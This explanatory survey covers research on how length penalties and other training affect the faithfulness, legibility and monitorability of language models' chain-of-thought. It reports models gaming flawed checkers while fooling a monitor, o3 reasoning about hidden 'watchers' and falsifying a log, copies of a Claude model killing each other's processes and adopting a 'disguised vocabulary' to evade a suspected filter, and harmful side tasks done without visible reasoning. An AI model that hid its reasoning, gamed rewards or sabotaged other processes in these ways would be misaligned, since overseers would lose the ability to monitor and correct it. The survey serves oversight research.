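Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, applied the reward formula described above to two small models. DeepSeek had made these by training Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the output of its much larger R1. Only 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,200 maths problems changed how the models wrote. The original 7B model took more than a page to answer "How much is 1+1?", while one of the retrained models answered within a few tokens.

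Here are some of the 7B model's results on three standard tests:

| Test | Reduction in tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 65% | 1.7% |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 37% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 16% | 3.3% |

The model shortened its reasoning most on easy problems, where it had probably been wasting the most tokens. A stronger penalty (α = 0.2) increased the reduction to 83% on GSM8K and 27% on AIME.

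Much of the lost reasoning was checking and backtracking. On MATH500, the original model backtracked about 19 times per answer, often with a word such as "wait", verified its work 4.6 times and tried another approach 6.3 times. With the strongest penalty, α = 0.4, backtracking fell to 6.4 times per answer, verification to 1.2 and attempts at another approach to 2.1.

Arora and Zanette also tested whether the shorter reasoning was still faithful. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". When a model switched to the hinted answer, a program searched its reasoning for words like "Stanford" or "professor". It found such a word in 62% of these cases for the original model and in 48 to 58% for the penalised models. The lowest figure came from α = 0.1, which wasn't the strongest penalty. For a model without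 reasoning training, the figure was 30%.

### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

In early 2026, two researchers ran a similar test and got the opposite result, with faithfulness rising as the reasoning got shorter. They used the same reward formula to train Qwen3-4B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, and they also tested the 7B models that Arora and Zanette had trained. Qwen3-4B did about as well as before on problems from a 2025 maths competition, so the penalty had not obviously damaged it.

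The disagreement is mostly about what to count as faithful reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the professor thinks the answer is A, says it should work the problem out itself, and then switches to A. A keyword search finds "professor" and counts this reasoning as faithful. The 2026 researchers instead had a language model read the reasoning and count it as faithful only if it gave the hint, here the professor's opinion, as a reason for the answer. The example fails that test because the model denies the influence that changed its answer.

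When the researchers went back to the keyword search, they reproduced all but one of the original figures to within the margin of error. So the same models could score lower on mentions and higher on admissions. With invented numbers, a model might mention the professor in 60 out of 100 switched answers and admit to following the hint in 20 of them. After training, it might mention the professor in 50 and admit to following the hint in 30. The answers that mention the professor without admitting to following the hint would have fallen from 40 to 20.

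The stricter count is closer to what faithfulness means. But a bare mention is still useful to an overseer, who can then check whether the hint changed the answer. The drop in mentions therefore makes the model harder to monitor, even if its reasoning has become more faithful in the answers where it does discuss the hint.

The rise in admissions has no good explanation yet. The penalised model was more faithful even when the researchers compared answers of the same length, which suggests that the penalty did more than produce more short answers, which may have always been more faithful. With the strongest penalty, about 59% of the improvement remained after they allowed for length.

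They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input. They worded the question in two opposite ways, so that a model that always answered yes would gain nothing. When its reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original to report using it.

Both methods are fragile, though. Moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or end changed the faithfulness rate considerably, even with the same keyword search.

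A preprint summarised by the news site NeuronFeed also found a drop in mentions. In tests on versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, mentions of misleading hints were 7 to 35 percentage points less frequent in shorter reasoning, but the hints still steered the answers at nearly the same rate. This fits Arora and Zanette's result, but it doesn't establish how often the models acknowledged that a hint had influenced them.

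### Three penalties on three models

The kind of penalty also matters. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three methods:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens. An attempt that hasn't reached its answer by then earns nothing, but a model gains nothing by finishing far below the limit.
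- **L1** puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 512 tokens", and reduces the reward for missing it in either direction.
- **Group length penalty (GLP)**, from the developers of the Kimi models, gives right answers a higher reward if they are shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by adding something to the prompt that might sway the model. A second model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the addition had influenced the answer. The monitorability score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

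One test added information about the user's views to see whether the model would tell users what they wanted to hear. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below the model it was trained from, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The trained models kept writing things like "Since Greg is left leaning", which takes only a few tokens.

The other test used medical questions with a misleading line, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's shortest target, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

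The reasoning failed in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the misleading line. The monitor classified the line as ignored in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the line but used it to support a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search for "colleagues" would have counted that sentence as faithful, although it presents the colleagues as agreeing with the model when they had changed its answer.

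Heavy compression can hurt even when the test is stricter than a keyword search. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2026 hint experiment, because the researchers expected the improvement to break down at some point and could not shorten the reasoning further without ruining the model.

The damage depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning was. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 on the medical questions against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, but length is not a safe guide when comparing different models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that letting models write at greater length in training may limit gains in monitorability, even when it improves their performance.

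Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with different results. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on the number of words.

### Readable reasoning from an erratic model

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested faithfulness without hints. They showed a second model a question, the first model's answer and a similar new question, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to the new one. It predicted once without the first model's reasoning and once with it. If the reasoning is faithful, reading it should improve the predictions.

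For the original Olmo3-7B, predictions were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it, so the reasoning removed 13.7 of the 35.8 percentage points of error, or 38%. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, predictions were right 65.0% of the time without the reasoning and 72.4% with it, so the reasoning removed only 21% of the error.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and penalty. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without reducing either score.

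When the score did fall, it was usually because the model had become less consistent. On one task, Olmo3-7B predicted from a short description whether a patient had diabetes. The original model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor.

After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, the model said yes in 91% of answers about patients with diabetic glucose, about half of those about patients with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter of those about patients with normal glucose. When glucose was slightly raised, the model's reasoning still named it as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed from that reasoning. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

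An overseer could have understood all of that reasoning and still predicted the model badly. No codebook or translation would help, because the model often gave different answers to the same question.

### Padding, accuracy and shortcuts

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the cut-off method, looked more closely at what a model stops writing. In one example, a woman called Suzanne goes for a four-mile walk every three days, and the model has to find the smallest distance she could walk in February.

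With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the original model used 453 to interpret the question, 354 to reach a wrong answer (40 miles) and 991 to check it. It reached the limit just after starting a second attempt. After training, the model used 166 tokens to interpret the question, 337 to reach the same wrong answer and 324 to check it. It then found the right answer, 36 miles, by starting the walks in the problem on 2 February. The whole solution took 1,375 tokens, and the model had room for a second attempt because it had used fewer tokens on the first.

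Word counts on MATH500 show a similar change. Hesitation phrases, such as "wait" and "hold on", became much rarer per thousand tokens, and checking phrases became slightly rarer. Words that go with the working itself, such as "therefore", became slightly more common.

Padding can be removed without losing accuracy, but results vary. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces a method called SwAP and argues that penalising a whole chain of thought may remove essential steps along with useless ones. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) blame the lost accuracy on poor training technique. They kept the simplest penalty, a length cut-off, and improved the reinforcement learning around it. The table gives average results across several maths tests, except for Arora and Zanette's result, which is for MATH500 alone.

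| Experiment | Model | Penalty | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | DeepSeek's 7B model | relative to other right answers | −37% | −2.2% |
| Hou and colleagues | DeepSeek's 1.5B model | cut-off, lowered in stages | −65% | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| Hou and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B | cut-off, lowered in stages | −43% | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| Hou and colleagues | QwQ-32B | cut-off, lowered in stages | −49% | 85.6% → 82.4% |
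| *Stepwise Penalization* | a 1.5B model | SwAP | −64.3% | +5.7% |
| *Stepwise Penalization* | a 7B model | SwAP | −50.8% | higher on every test |
| Liu and colleagues | reasoning models | cut-off | over −70% | above earlier methods |

The rows from Hou and colleagues suggest why accuracy sometimes rises. Only DeepSeek's 1.5B model improved, and it had learned to reason by imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B had already had such training, and halving the length of their reasoning lowered their accuracy by two or three points. Some of the gain in DeepSeek's model therefore probably came from the extra training and not from the shorter reasoning, and the same may be true of SwAP's gains.

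Very long reasoning can also lower accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several penalties on maths and programming problems and finds that accuracy peaks at a medium length. Beyond that length, the answer a model gives most often over many attempts is more likely to be right, but single attempts differ from it more often. A mild penalty might therefore raise accuracy by making attempts more consistent, while a severe one would remove working that the model needs. Hou and colleagues saw something like this limit when they shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning on AIME problems. Accuracy dropped little when they cut it from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000, but fell sharply when they cut further.

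Accuracy can depend more on which parts of its reasoning a model compresses than on how much it compresses. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to replace stretches of their reasoning with vectors, lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. When they compressed arbitrary stretches of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, its accuracy on a set of hard arithmetic problems fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they used the same compressor but kept the numbers in the reasoning as text, accuracy fell only to 51.8%. Telegraph users had also found that numbers needed extra protection. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, learned to choose what to compress, and it wrote 58.4% fewer reasoning tokens while losing 2.8 points of accuracy.

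A model can also save tokens by switching to a less careful method. The researchers who repeated the hint test gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling mistakes it contained. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes.

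With 100 attempts per model, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty, so the result is only suggestive. But the way the model failed is informative. It chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. Asking the model to think step by step made it go back to checking every word. Someone reading the reasoning could have noticed the shortcut, because the model wrote that it was going paragraph by paragraph.

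### Omission and a reward for informative reasoning

Models can also learn to leave out the important part without any length penalty. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7B Qwen models on three tasks where cheating paid:

- On a programming task, the model could write code that passed the two tests it had seen but failed a third, hidden one.
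- On a maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct.
- On a task about translating theorems into the formal language Lean, the checker accepted any statement with valid syntax, even a meaningless one.

In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues give an example from the maths task in which the model must work out how much of a melting snowball remains. The model concludes in its reasoning that half is left, then answers −50. The monitor, which saw only the reasoning, judged the solution genuine.

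In that example, the reasoning and the answer have nothing to do with each other. Anwar and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward for reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the training program calculates, for each attempt:

score = log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts)

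Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average across all 16. The score is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the model is equally likely to answer −50 whatever it has written, the two probabilities are the same and the score is log(1) = 0. The program then adjusts the score for the length of the answer and caps the reward.

GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it includes):

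| What the training rewarded | Programming | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| passing the checks | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| passing the checks and looking honest to the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| both, plus informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The full set of rewards raised coverage by 1.8 points on programming, 1.2 on maths and 1.5 on Lean, compared with training only to pass the checks. The model also learned to stop cheating on the programming task, never started cheating on the maths task and cheated less on Lean. GPT-5.4-mini also rated legibility, which hardly changed and was above 3.9 out of 4 in every case, even where coverage was below 1.

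The coverage scores may also be unreliable. On the maths task, the model that learned to fool the monitor scored 3.27, nearly as high as the one trained to be informative. It wrote out a full solution and then gave a different answer, as in the snowball example. GPT-5.4-mini may have scored it highly because it showed so much working.

These figures come from models trained separately under different rewards, so they don't measure how much further training can restore one model's monitorability. In the earlier version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues do report that a later round of training with the informative reward restored monitorability where it had declined. But the decline in their three tasks came from rewarding flawed checks, sometimes together with a reward for satisfying the monitor. An informative reward might also protect reasoning from a length penalty, since it would encourage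 the model to keep the steps that lead to its answer. Testing that would require training a model with that reward and a length penalty together.

A model might also learn to cheat on the new reward by repeating its answer in the reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and told it that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The repetition brought the model little extra reward, because the reward also requires the answer to be less likely after the reasoning from other attempts, which often contained the same answer.

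### Which effects have appeared

Sorted by effect, the experiments with length penalties look like this:

| Effect | Observed? | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of padding | yes, repeatedly | less hesitation and rechecking, in Hou and colleagues |
| Omission of relevant content | yes, mostly under heavy compression | misleading medical advice that the reasoning no longer mentions, in Lewis-Lim and colleagues |
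| Shortcuts | yes, in a small test | checking spelling by the paragraph |
| Lost accuracy | often, though some methods avoid it | QwQ-32B, down 3.2 points |
| Private code | no | none |

The erratic diabetes predictions that Lewis-Lim and colleagues reported don't fit neatly into any of these rows. The closest is lost accuracy, but the problem for an overseer is that the answers became unpredictable, whether or not they were right.

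The best direct evidence against a private code comes from Hou and colleagues, who measured the perplexity of the reasoning with a separate Qwen maths model. If the penalised models had packed more meaning into each token, the text should have become harder to predict. It hardly changed:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.95 | 2.02 |
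| QwQ-32B | 2.37 | 2.24 |

A perplexity of 1.9 is about 0.93 bits per token, far below the maximum of more than 16. The models wrote less, but about as densely as before. BabelTele, by contrast, had 18 times the perplexity of the original passages. This test would not catch every private code, because a code can be written in predictable English, as when a reporter wired "Send me $250" to announce a bombardment.

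One length penalty did produce text that some overseers could not read. MacDermott and colleagues trained models with a penalty on words, and according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter may treat a whole sentence as one word. If that is what happened, the models exploited the way words were counted, much as telegraph customers did when they joined two code words and paid for one. Overseers who don't read Chinese could still have the reasoning translated, because Chinese is a public language and not a private code.

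The vectors in Xie and colleagues' experiment are much harder to read than Chinese, and the training reward counted only written tokens, so the model could use vectors without penalty. But the researchers designed the vectors and trained the model to use them. The experiment is therefore evidence that developers can build unreadable reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a model would invent its own under a length penalty.

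Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about human readers. Researchers mainly used keyword searches, perplexity and the judgments of other models. Even the legibility scores in Anwar and colleagues' study are GPT-5.4-mini's estimates of what a person could follow. Models and people can differ a great deal on legibility, as Gemini and the students did when reading BabelTele.

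## Why is some deployed models' reasoning hard to read?

Experiments with length penalties have not produced a private code, but several deployed models write reasoning that people struggle to follow. The usual examples are OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model would support the comparison with telegrams if its strange text were shorter than plain English and meant something to the model, and if its developer had used a length penalty. None of these models clearly meets all three conditions.

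### Repeated words in o3

OpenAI trained o3, which came out in 2025, to write a long chain of thought before answering. On hard questions its reasoning often starts as slightly odd English and then fills up with words that don't seem to belong, such as "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". One much-quoted fragment reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

These words are common in o3's reasoning. Researchers found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often there as in web text from 2017. At that rate, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear six times in every thousand.

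Compression doesn't explain the repetition well, because predictable words carry little information. After three "disclaims" in a row, a reader might be 90% sure that the next word is "disclaim" too. If so, that word carries about 0.15 bits, whereas a token can carry up to 16.6. In one transcript, an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. The last 13 copies added 182 words but no new information. A telegraph company would have charged for each of those words, and a length penalty would have counted each one against the model.

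The repeats might still give o3 room to calculate, as meaningless filler apparently did for GPT-6 Astra. But o3 would then be using more tokens to get more computation, which a length penalty discourages.

A likelier cause is safety training, which comes at a later stage. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that the company teaches its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. Bronson Schoen, who has studied versions of o3 from before and after its safety training, says the extreme repetition comes almost entirely from that stage. OpenAI trained the model on examples of reasoning, so the repetition may be a side effect of trying to improve its reasoning.

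### Ordinary words with new meanings

o3 was not easy to read before its safety training either. In *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the model through part of its reinforcement learning. They were looking for "metagaming", their word for reasoning about how someone might be grading or watching the model, outside the story in the prompt.

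In one test, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. Its reasoning included the sentence "Myself as ChatGPT may circumvent that to guarantee accuracy but might violate instructions." The grammar is odd, but a reader can follow the sentence. The odd wording isn't compression, since "Myself" is longer than "I".

The vocabulary caused more trouble. Early in this training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and they increasingly referred to whatever was overseeing or scoring the model, with no connection to the story. This gradual change in what a word means to its user is called semantic drift. According to the OpenAI post, finding these words took extensive manual review, while "disclaim" and "illusions" were easier to spot because researchers could look for words whose frequencies differed extremely from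 those in ordinary web text.

An ordinary word with a new meaning can mislead a reader more than nonsense does. Someone who reads "disclaim disclaim synergy" knows they haven't understood it. But if the prompt's story is set in a factory, a reader might take "watchers" to mean security guards and read on, when the model means the people testing it. The word "buy" misled Frank Primrose's agent in the same way. A program that searched the reasoning for "reward" or "grader" would also miss "scoreboard".

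"Redwood" is another example. The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly named organisations such as Redwood Research as the tester. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing. Across the five tests they focused on, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". An overseer who took the word literally would think the model meant one particular organisation.

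There is little sign that these changes shortened the text. In one of the tests, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. A length penalty could have that effect if the model fitted more thoughts into the same space, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used one for o3. But brevity doesn't explain the choice of "scoreboard" over "grader", because "scoreboard" is longer.

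Working out the vocabulary doesn't make the reasoning fully clear. The metagaming post describes o3's reasoning as so long, non-linear and reliant on the model's own terms that it fits many incompatible explanations for why the model acted as it did.

### The gibberish from R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed languages and repeated themselves, so DeepSeek tried to make the reasoning of its next model, R1, easier to read.

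The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* suggested that these steps had not worked very well. Its author, who writes as Jozdien, collected reasoning from 14 models and had GPT-4o score how hard it was to read, with higher scores for worse text. R1 attempted 100 very difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond set three times each, without the multiple-choice options. It averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its attempts scored above 7. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output about 3.3.

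Some of R1's text really was gibberish. One chain of thought included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

The R1 result has since fallen apart. Anyone can download R1, so many companies sell access to their own copies, and a company that sets the model up badly will get bad text from it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), by a researcher known as nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company's copy. Jozdien's requests had all gone to a company called Targon, while nostalgebraist used one called Novita. The results for the two copies of the model were:

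| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of Novita's attempts scored above 5, and only three scored 5. GPT-4o called all three "moderately legible". Both companies had apparently rounded the model's numbers to the same precision, so that doesn't explain the gap. (nostalgebraist also couldn't reproduce the study's 29.4% from its own data, and got 20.3%.)

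Of the 60 most illegible attempts, 42 ended in a wrong answer. This suggests the gibberish wasn't a private code, which should have helped the model answer correctly. Hard questions might produce both gibberish and mistakes, so it is fairer to compare copies of the model on the same questions. On the questions where Targon's copy had reasoned most illegibly, it was wrong 78% of the time, and Novita's copy was wrong 48% of the time.

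Jozdien found the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad setups had contaminated the results, leaving some of the study's claims unsupported. GPT-4o had also given some high scores to text that was readable but hard to follow.

However, Jozdien pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than readable reasoning and still better than none. The original study ran 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little relationship between legibility and accuracy overall, although there were many individual questions where the more readable attempts tended to be more accurate, or less. A more direct test would be to stop the model when its reasoning becomes illegible and make it answer. nostalgebraist suspects that this would lower accuracy only a little but hasn't tried it.

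R1's gibberish is therefore more like a telegram garbled in transmission than one written in code. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't show whether R1-Zero's problems, which DeepSeek itself had noticed, have the same cause. Jozdien thinks the results for Alibaba's Qwen models may also depend less on how a company runs them, but isn't confident.

### Claude Fable 5 and the card puzzle

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Usually this means "dense, jargon-filled, or telegraphic writing", but in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible.

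The most extreme example comes from a card puzzle used in training. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in ordinary language, but in most of the long attempts its reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. The published excerpt is a mass of card symbols, arrows and skull emojis, with hyphens joining nearly all the words.

Some of the excerpt is readable with a little knowledge of solitaire. The puzzle looks like FreeCell, in which the player builds columns of alternating colours and can set a few cards aside in spare cells. "9♥-drains-to-10♠-THE-MOMENT-10♠-is-free" must mean that the nine of hearts can go onto the ten of spades as soon as the ten is available. A set of three cards followed by "FULL" presumably means that the spare cells are occupied. The excerpt also contains screams, German swearing and a complaint that the jack of diamonds is "THE-NEW-CANCER". A patient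 card player could probably work out much more, because doing so mostly requires knowing the rules of the game and the position of the cards.

The excerpt is compressed in some places and needlessly long in others. An arrow replaces "can move to", but repeating a skull four times or writing a scream with a dozen As adds length without adding meaning. The model also usually returns to a more normal style just before it uses a tool or answers a person, so it can still write plainly.

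Anthropic also ran about 2,900 automated test sessions on the model and had another model judge them. Illegible reasoning was clearly more common than in three earlier Claude models, but misleading reasoning was about as common as in the two most recent of them. In another test, a judge checked whether the model's reasoning on maths and physics problems with a few known solutions contained one of those solutions. It did about as often as other Claude models' reasoning, so the new style had apparently not caused the model to leave out more steps.

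Britain's AI Security Institute expected the model to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, partly for reasons unrelated to dense writing. The model could often complete a harmful side task without any written reasoning. It also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic agreed that the model was harder to monitor than recent Opus models but thought Claude Mythos Preview was at least as hard.

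It isn't clear why the writing became denser. Anthropic's account of the card puzzle doesn't mention a length penalty. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says customers can lower the model's "effort" if a task takes longer than necessary, but that doesn't show how Anthropic trained it. An earlier Claude model that reviewed a draft of the system card and had access to internal discussions listed legibility among the things that had got worse. It added that staff had expected some of these declines as "likely consequences of decisions made to improve other aspects of the model", without saying which.

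The trend seems to have continued in a later model. In a passage quoted in the post *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, Anthropic reports some increase in illegible thinking and occasional "highly-compressed reasoning that can be somewhat hard to follow".

The system card also contains one case in which the model tried to hide what it meant. Anthropic had several copies working on maths problems, and some started by accident in the same directory, with shared files. They began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The disguise was meant to get past an imagined censor, like the message "Send me $250" that reporters wired from Cuba, rather than to save tokens.

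### Shorthand that costs more tokens

DeepSeek did report a length penalty for V3.2, a model with terse reasoning. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. The LessWrong writer who thinks models imitate people's hurried notes studied V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals.

V3.2 gets terser as it goes along. It starts in nearly complete sentences, then drops verbs such as "is" and "are" and stops putting spaces after commas. It also shortens the animals' names. These abbreviations don't save tokens, though they look like the beginning of a code. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the names written out in full.

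"Dg" is quicker for a person taking notes to write than "Dog", but it uses more tokens, so a model under pressure to save tokens has no reason to learn it. The occasional Chinese in these models' reasoning also looks like human writing. In one example, a model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last character of each phrase is pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

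The length penalty may still have mattered. Human writing includes both careful essays and scribbled notes, and notes usually take fewer tokens, even if some of their abbreviations don't. A length penalty could push a model toward the style of notes as a whole, and the model would then imitate even the abbreviations that save no tokens.

Here is how the cases compare:

| Case | Shorter than plain English? | Meaningful? | Length penalty? |
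|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words in o3 | no | probably not | unknown |
| "Watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3 | no | yes | unknown |
| Gibberish from R1 | no | apparently not | none known |
| Claude's card puzzle | in places | much of it | unknown |
| DeepSeek V3.2's notes | in words, but not always in tokens | yes | yes |

The only case with a known length penalty is also one of the easiest to read.

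### Does language drift by default?

In 2026 Schoen, nostalgebraist and the LessWrong writer argued about this evidence online. None of them thought that a model had invented a new language, and they all thought that o3's loops of repeated words were probably useless. They disagreed about whether reinforcement learning changes the meanings of words when a developer does nothing to prevent it.

Schoen thinks some deployed models' reasoning is hard to read partly because the meanings of words drift during training. The best evidence comes from o3. The study of its training compared earlier and later versions of the model and found that the same words had changed meaning. R1-Zero's reasoning also needed repair to make it readable. Schoen suspects that length penalties, which developers commonly use, add some compression, but considers drift the harder problem for readers. People's private notes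 are a milder example of this problem, since they are technically in English but often make sense only to the writer.

The LessWrong writer is less impressed by words like "watchers", because bored nine-year-olds can invent a stranger language in five minutes. The writer counts only two independent sources of evidence for truly alien reasoning, Jozdien's study and OpenAI's models, and the rerun has badly weakened the evidence from Jozdien's study. OpenAI's newer models may not add much evidence, because the company probably trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, GPT-5 inherited "marinade" from o3, and its use of the word doesn't show that training produced it twice. The writer expects OpenAI to remove these habits eventually, since they look like faults and bring no benefit.

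Some of the figures count against the writer's view. The writer first assumed that researchers had picked the strangest example in a thousand, but accepted that the odd words were very common after someone produced the figures for "overshadow". GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, also shows little sign of cleaner reasoning. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, up from 0.016% for GPT-5. Most of these foreign words made sense in context, so a translator could handle them, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

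nostalgebraist's main argument is that o3 is an outlier. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other companies write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or probably had much more reinforcement learning. If drift were the normal result, someone else should have produced another o3 by following a simple recipe and not caring about legibility. nostalgebraist thinks R1-Zero is roughly what that recipe produces, and remembers it as much easier to read than o3. On this view, legibility depends on messy details, such as how the model wrote before reinforcement learning began.

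Schoen and nostalgebraist also disagree about whether o3's odd words serve any function in its reasoning. nostalgebraist notes that models seem confused by these words in a prompt. Schoen replies that this proves little, because a model may treat its own reasoning differently from text that someone gives it.

Schoen has the better evidence that drift can happen, since the o3 study documented it in progress. But one developer's model isn't enough to show what happens by default, and judging by other companies' models, drift as severe as o3's seems avoidable. Neither side has much evidence about length penalties. Compression explains Claude's arrows and V3.2's missing verbs fairly well, but it explains o3's reasoning poorly.

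### Models trained to be readable

Many of the readable models are weaker evidence because their developers shaped how the reasoning was written. DeepSeek built R1 on the approach behind R1-Zero, but first trained the model on examples of readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then rewarded the model for staying in one language, as Mistral did, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples, which pulled the model back toward ordinary language.

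Anthropic used to reward or penalise the text of Claude's reasoning directly. It says it stopped with Claude 4.5, but still began training later models on the reasoning of earlier ones. A readable style could therefore persist for several generations after the rewards stopped, just as o3's odd words may have persisted in GPT-5. During Claude Fable 5's training, technical errors again let the reasoning affect the model's rewards, in what Anthropic calls a small fraction of episodes.

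A readable chain of thought from R1 or Claude therefore shows that a developer can produce one, but it gives little evidence of what the same model would have written without this training. Outsiders generally don't know what Google and xAI did to their models' reasoning.

nostalgebraist objected that this argument can become impossible to refute. If unreadable reasoning counts as evidence of drift, while readable reasoning only means that the developer must have intervened, no model could ever count against the theory. The effect of an intervention is also hard to predict. OpenAI's safety training involved the reasoning directly, and in o3 it seems to have made the text worse, which surprised both nostalgebraist and Schoen.

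A fair test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point with the same reinforcement learning, but give only one of them readable examples and language rewards. A second pair could differ only in the length penalty. Among released models, R1-Zero is the closest to the copy without readable examples or language rewards. The study of o3 during training comes closest to observing a model as it changes.

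Training for readability can also remove text that an overseer wants to see. One test in the OpenAI post gives o3 a reason to falsify a log. Before the later training, 54.9% of its attempts included reasoning about being graded or watched, and it misbehaved in 95.2% of them. In the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or only to stop writing about the grader. In March 2026 the researchers were still working on a way to tell the difference.
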